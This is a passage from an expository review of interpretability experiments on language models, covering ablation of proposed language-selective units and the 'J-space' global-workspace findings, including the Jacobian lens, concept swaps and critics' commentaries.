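These results show that the models need the selected units to produce text, but not that the units carry out a computation specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units cannot understand its input and so cannot do any task posed in words. If such a model failed at reasoning, the failure would not show whether the units serve language specifically or are needed for all processing.

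The researchers found that the units were less active for arithmetic equations and computer code than for sentences. This is evidence about what activates the units, not about which tasks depend on them.

Hanna and colleagues suggest that the ablation may have removed outliers, units with values up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer. The values of such units could easily differ greatly between sentences and invented words, and zeroing them could ruin any computation, as zeroing massive activations can. If a model had two such units out of 4,096 in each layer, they would make up only 0.05% of its units, and a random 1% of units would miss almost all of them. Comparison with random units therefore does not rule out this explanation.

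Two features of the experiment count somewhat against the possibility that the selected units were just outliers with large activations. The researchers selected units with a statistical test that accounts for each unit's variability, so large values alone would not be enough. They also used similar methods to look for units that serve demanding reasoning or reasoning about other people's beliefs. Ablating those units had the predicted selective effect in only three of ten models for demanding reasoning and four of ten for reasoning about beliefs, so ablating units chosen by a difference in activation does not always break a model. But these comparisons were between two sets of meaningful text, which might activate the outliers equally.

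A more direct check would be to set the language units to their means, or to repeat the ablation after excluding the outliers. If the models could then write normally, we could learn little about language from the original damage.

There are also text tasks that need very little language. Hanna and colleagues used sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task of repeating the last of four random tokens. If ablating the language units did not impair performance on these tasks, that would be evidence that the units implement a language mechanism. If the model could no longer repeat a token, the units would probably serve text processing more generally.

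AlKhamissi, who works at the Swiss university EPFL, proposes another test in an article by the university. Researchers would remove the language units from a model that also processes images, then check whether it fails to read text in a picture but can still identify objects or do mathematical reasoning.

By contrast, ablating the neurons that Han and colleagues linked to language barely affected tasks in other domains, even though those tasks also used text. The methods may explain the difference. Han and colleagues selected neurons that help to distinguish one answer from another, and their ablation kept those neurons at a normal level of activity. These neurons may help the model choose between grammatical answers, while AlKhamissi and colleagues' units may include some that the model needs for any sentence.

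*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* reports that ablating a core shared by all the languages disrupted language modelling in all of them, while ablating the parts for a single language in the same models did more selective damage and preserved overall function. The selective damage suggests that some parts serve particular languages, but the disruption from ablating the core does not show what the core does.

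### The J-space, a proposed hub

The J-space, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, is a more developed case because they claim both that many parts of the model use it and that it has a definite role. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which specialised processes share selected information through a common system. The researchers tested this idea mainly on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

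#### The Jacobian lens

To find the J-space, the researchers measured how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the final stream vector, at the same token position and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂(final stream vector)/∂(stream vector at the chosen layer)

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, moving the stream along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. This method is called the Jacobian lens, after the matrix of derivatives.

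There are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions together may span the whole stream. The J-space is therefore the set of vectors one can make by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights, rather than an ordinary subspace. In any layer it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the stream.

#### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space by removing the ten most active J-space directions at each token position, across a band of layers. They spared the directions for the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to output next, so that the ablation would not delete the answer. They varied the ablation's strength by changing the band of layers, and also removed random directions from the medium band.

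The model kept writing fluently, and most of its next-token predictions on ordinary documents changed little. But on questions that need an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has, heavy ablation reduced accuracy from almost perfect to nearly zero. The researchers also tested fourteen tasks:

| Result of ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little change, even under heavy ablation | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, finding an answer in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging grammaticality |
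| Scores well below those of the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 | Multi-step questions, analogies, translation, trivia, summaries, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

The model also did better on mathematical word problems when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. The researchers suggest that writing down the intermediate steps reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

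The tasks in the two rows differ in more than their need for reasoning. Most of the tasks Claude could still do offer a small set of answers or contain the answer in the prompt, while most of those it failed require the model to produce the answer itself. A badly damaged model can still do fairly well on multiple-choice questions, as OLMo-7B did without its super weights. Claude was not that badly damaged, since it still wrote fluently and its scores on the first group of tasks stayed near normal. But some of the tasks it failed may be easier to disrupt.

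In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe a comparison that is less open to this objection. The model saw sequences whose first word determined the last. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, J-space ablation impaired the prediction of the last word when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. The topic and the type of answer were the same in both conditions, although the gap also made the task harder.

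#### Broad connections to the weights

Gurnee and colleagues tested how strongly later parts of the model respond to the J-space by passing one direction at a time through the next layer's MLP block and measuring the length of the output. In the middle layers, J-space directions produced outputs about ten times as long as random directions did. The directions along which individual neurons write produced outputs no longer than those from random directions.

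Part of this difference follows from how the researchers found the J-space. The Jacobian lens selects directions by their average effect on later output, so later blocks should respond strongly to them. The size of a response also does not show how many computations use a direction, though a separate analysis found that J-space directions connect to more neurons and have stronger connections.

The researchers then identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that best copied J-space directions from one token position to another. Zeroing these heads replaced about a third of the 25 leading words in the J-space at the worst-affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads from the same layers. The model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The researchers also added a concept to the stream and asked the model whether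 it noticed anything. Zeroing the heads reduced how often the model named the concept from 54% to 9%.

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a "broadcast hub" because of these connections. If a hub is defined by the damage that removing it causes, the J-space is only a partial hub, since the model can still do many tasks without it.

#### Critics and replications

The J-space's proposed role is to support flexible reasoning rather than automatic processing. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably predict which tasks need it. They suggest defining a task as automatic if the model can still do it after J-space ablation. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks do not need the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. To test the claim, researchers would have to classify the tasks before the ablation, as with the copying head.

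In the same collection of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible AI consciousness, question the comparison with a global workspace. In the traditional theory, the workspace sends information to every specialised module. Gurnee and colleagues did not show that the rest of the model consists of such modules. Butlin and colleagues argue that without these modules, it is unclear what broadcasting to the whole system would mean. They add that many circuits may not use the J-space at all.

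Dehaene and Naccache point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions use the same units that carry the rest of the model's information, so a researcher cannot remove the J-space by switching off a dedicated set of units.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. The results may depend on a model's size. When Gurnee and colleagues studied how ablation affects models' descriptions of experience, the smaller Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed the way the larger models' did.

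### Separating a channel from its content

A channel is a route by which one part of a model passes information to others, and its content is the information it carries on a particular prompt. A telephone line has a definite function, but cutting it ends every call without revealing what anyone was saying. Similarly, ablating a shared component can show that tasks depend on it, but not what information they get from it.

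A researcher can learn about the content by swapping it while leaving the channel working. If later parts use the content, the answer should change to match the replacement. In the toy network with a constant gain, swapping g between prompts would change nothing, which would show that g carries no information about the prompt.

#### Swapping France for China

Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts by exchanging their weights in the stream vector. Suppose the vector for a prompt about France contains 3 units of the "France" direction and 0.5 of the "China" direction. After the swap, it contains 0.5 of "France" and 3 of "China", and the rest of the vector stays the same.

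The same swap made the model give China's capital, language and continent when prompts asked about France's. An ablation could have damaged all three answers but could not have shown that they depended on which country the stream represented.

Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Most failures occurred where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, as was common with numbers. The model may process small numbers elsewhere or represent them along directions that the lens does not find.

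A swap might also work because the "spider" direction contains some of the answer "8". To test this, the researchers compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the model, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

They also represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the stream over prompts that implied it. The part of this average inside the J-space held only 10 to 15% of its variance, but swapping that part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest of the average did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its original values. Holding those values also keeps the original concept in place, where it competes with the replacement. The result therefore shows that the J-space usually determines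 the answer when it and the rest of the stream represent different concepts, but not that the rest of the stream holds nothing useful.

#### The same content in different tasks

Swaps can also show which tasks use a piece of content. The researchers gave the model eight passages in languages that the text never named, and swapped the language in the J-space while the model processed the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

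| Task | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still correct |

All four tasks need information about the language, so sorting them by topic would not have separated them. The word "Spanish" was also about equally visible in the J-space on all four, but only the first two depended on it. A researcher who only decoded the word would have wrongly concluded that the other two depended on it as well.

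An experiment on line lengths gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage, it broke lines at about the right width, although no character count appeared in the J-space. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46". After a swap in the J-space that replaced counts in the forties with counts in the sixties, it answered "65". The same swap did not change where it broke lines. The model evidently had the information in both cases, but used the J-space only when it had to report the number or reason with it.

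The role of a direction can also change with depth. Dehaene and Naccache describe prompts that hint at a concept, such as France, with instructions to name either that concept or something else in the same category. Removing the concept's direction in later layers made the model less likely to name the concept under either instruction. Removing it in earlier layers had little effect when the model was told to name the concept, but made the model about five times as likely to name it when told to name something else. The direction seems to help suppress the word in earlier layers and produce it in later ones.

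Swaps along single-word directions can miss part of a channel's content. Gurnee and colleagues note that many concepts have no single-token name and that the lens does not show how the model combines concepts. Mazaheri's transfer experiment had the same limit, because much of the effect remained after the J-space direction for the transferred language was removed.
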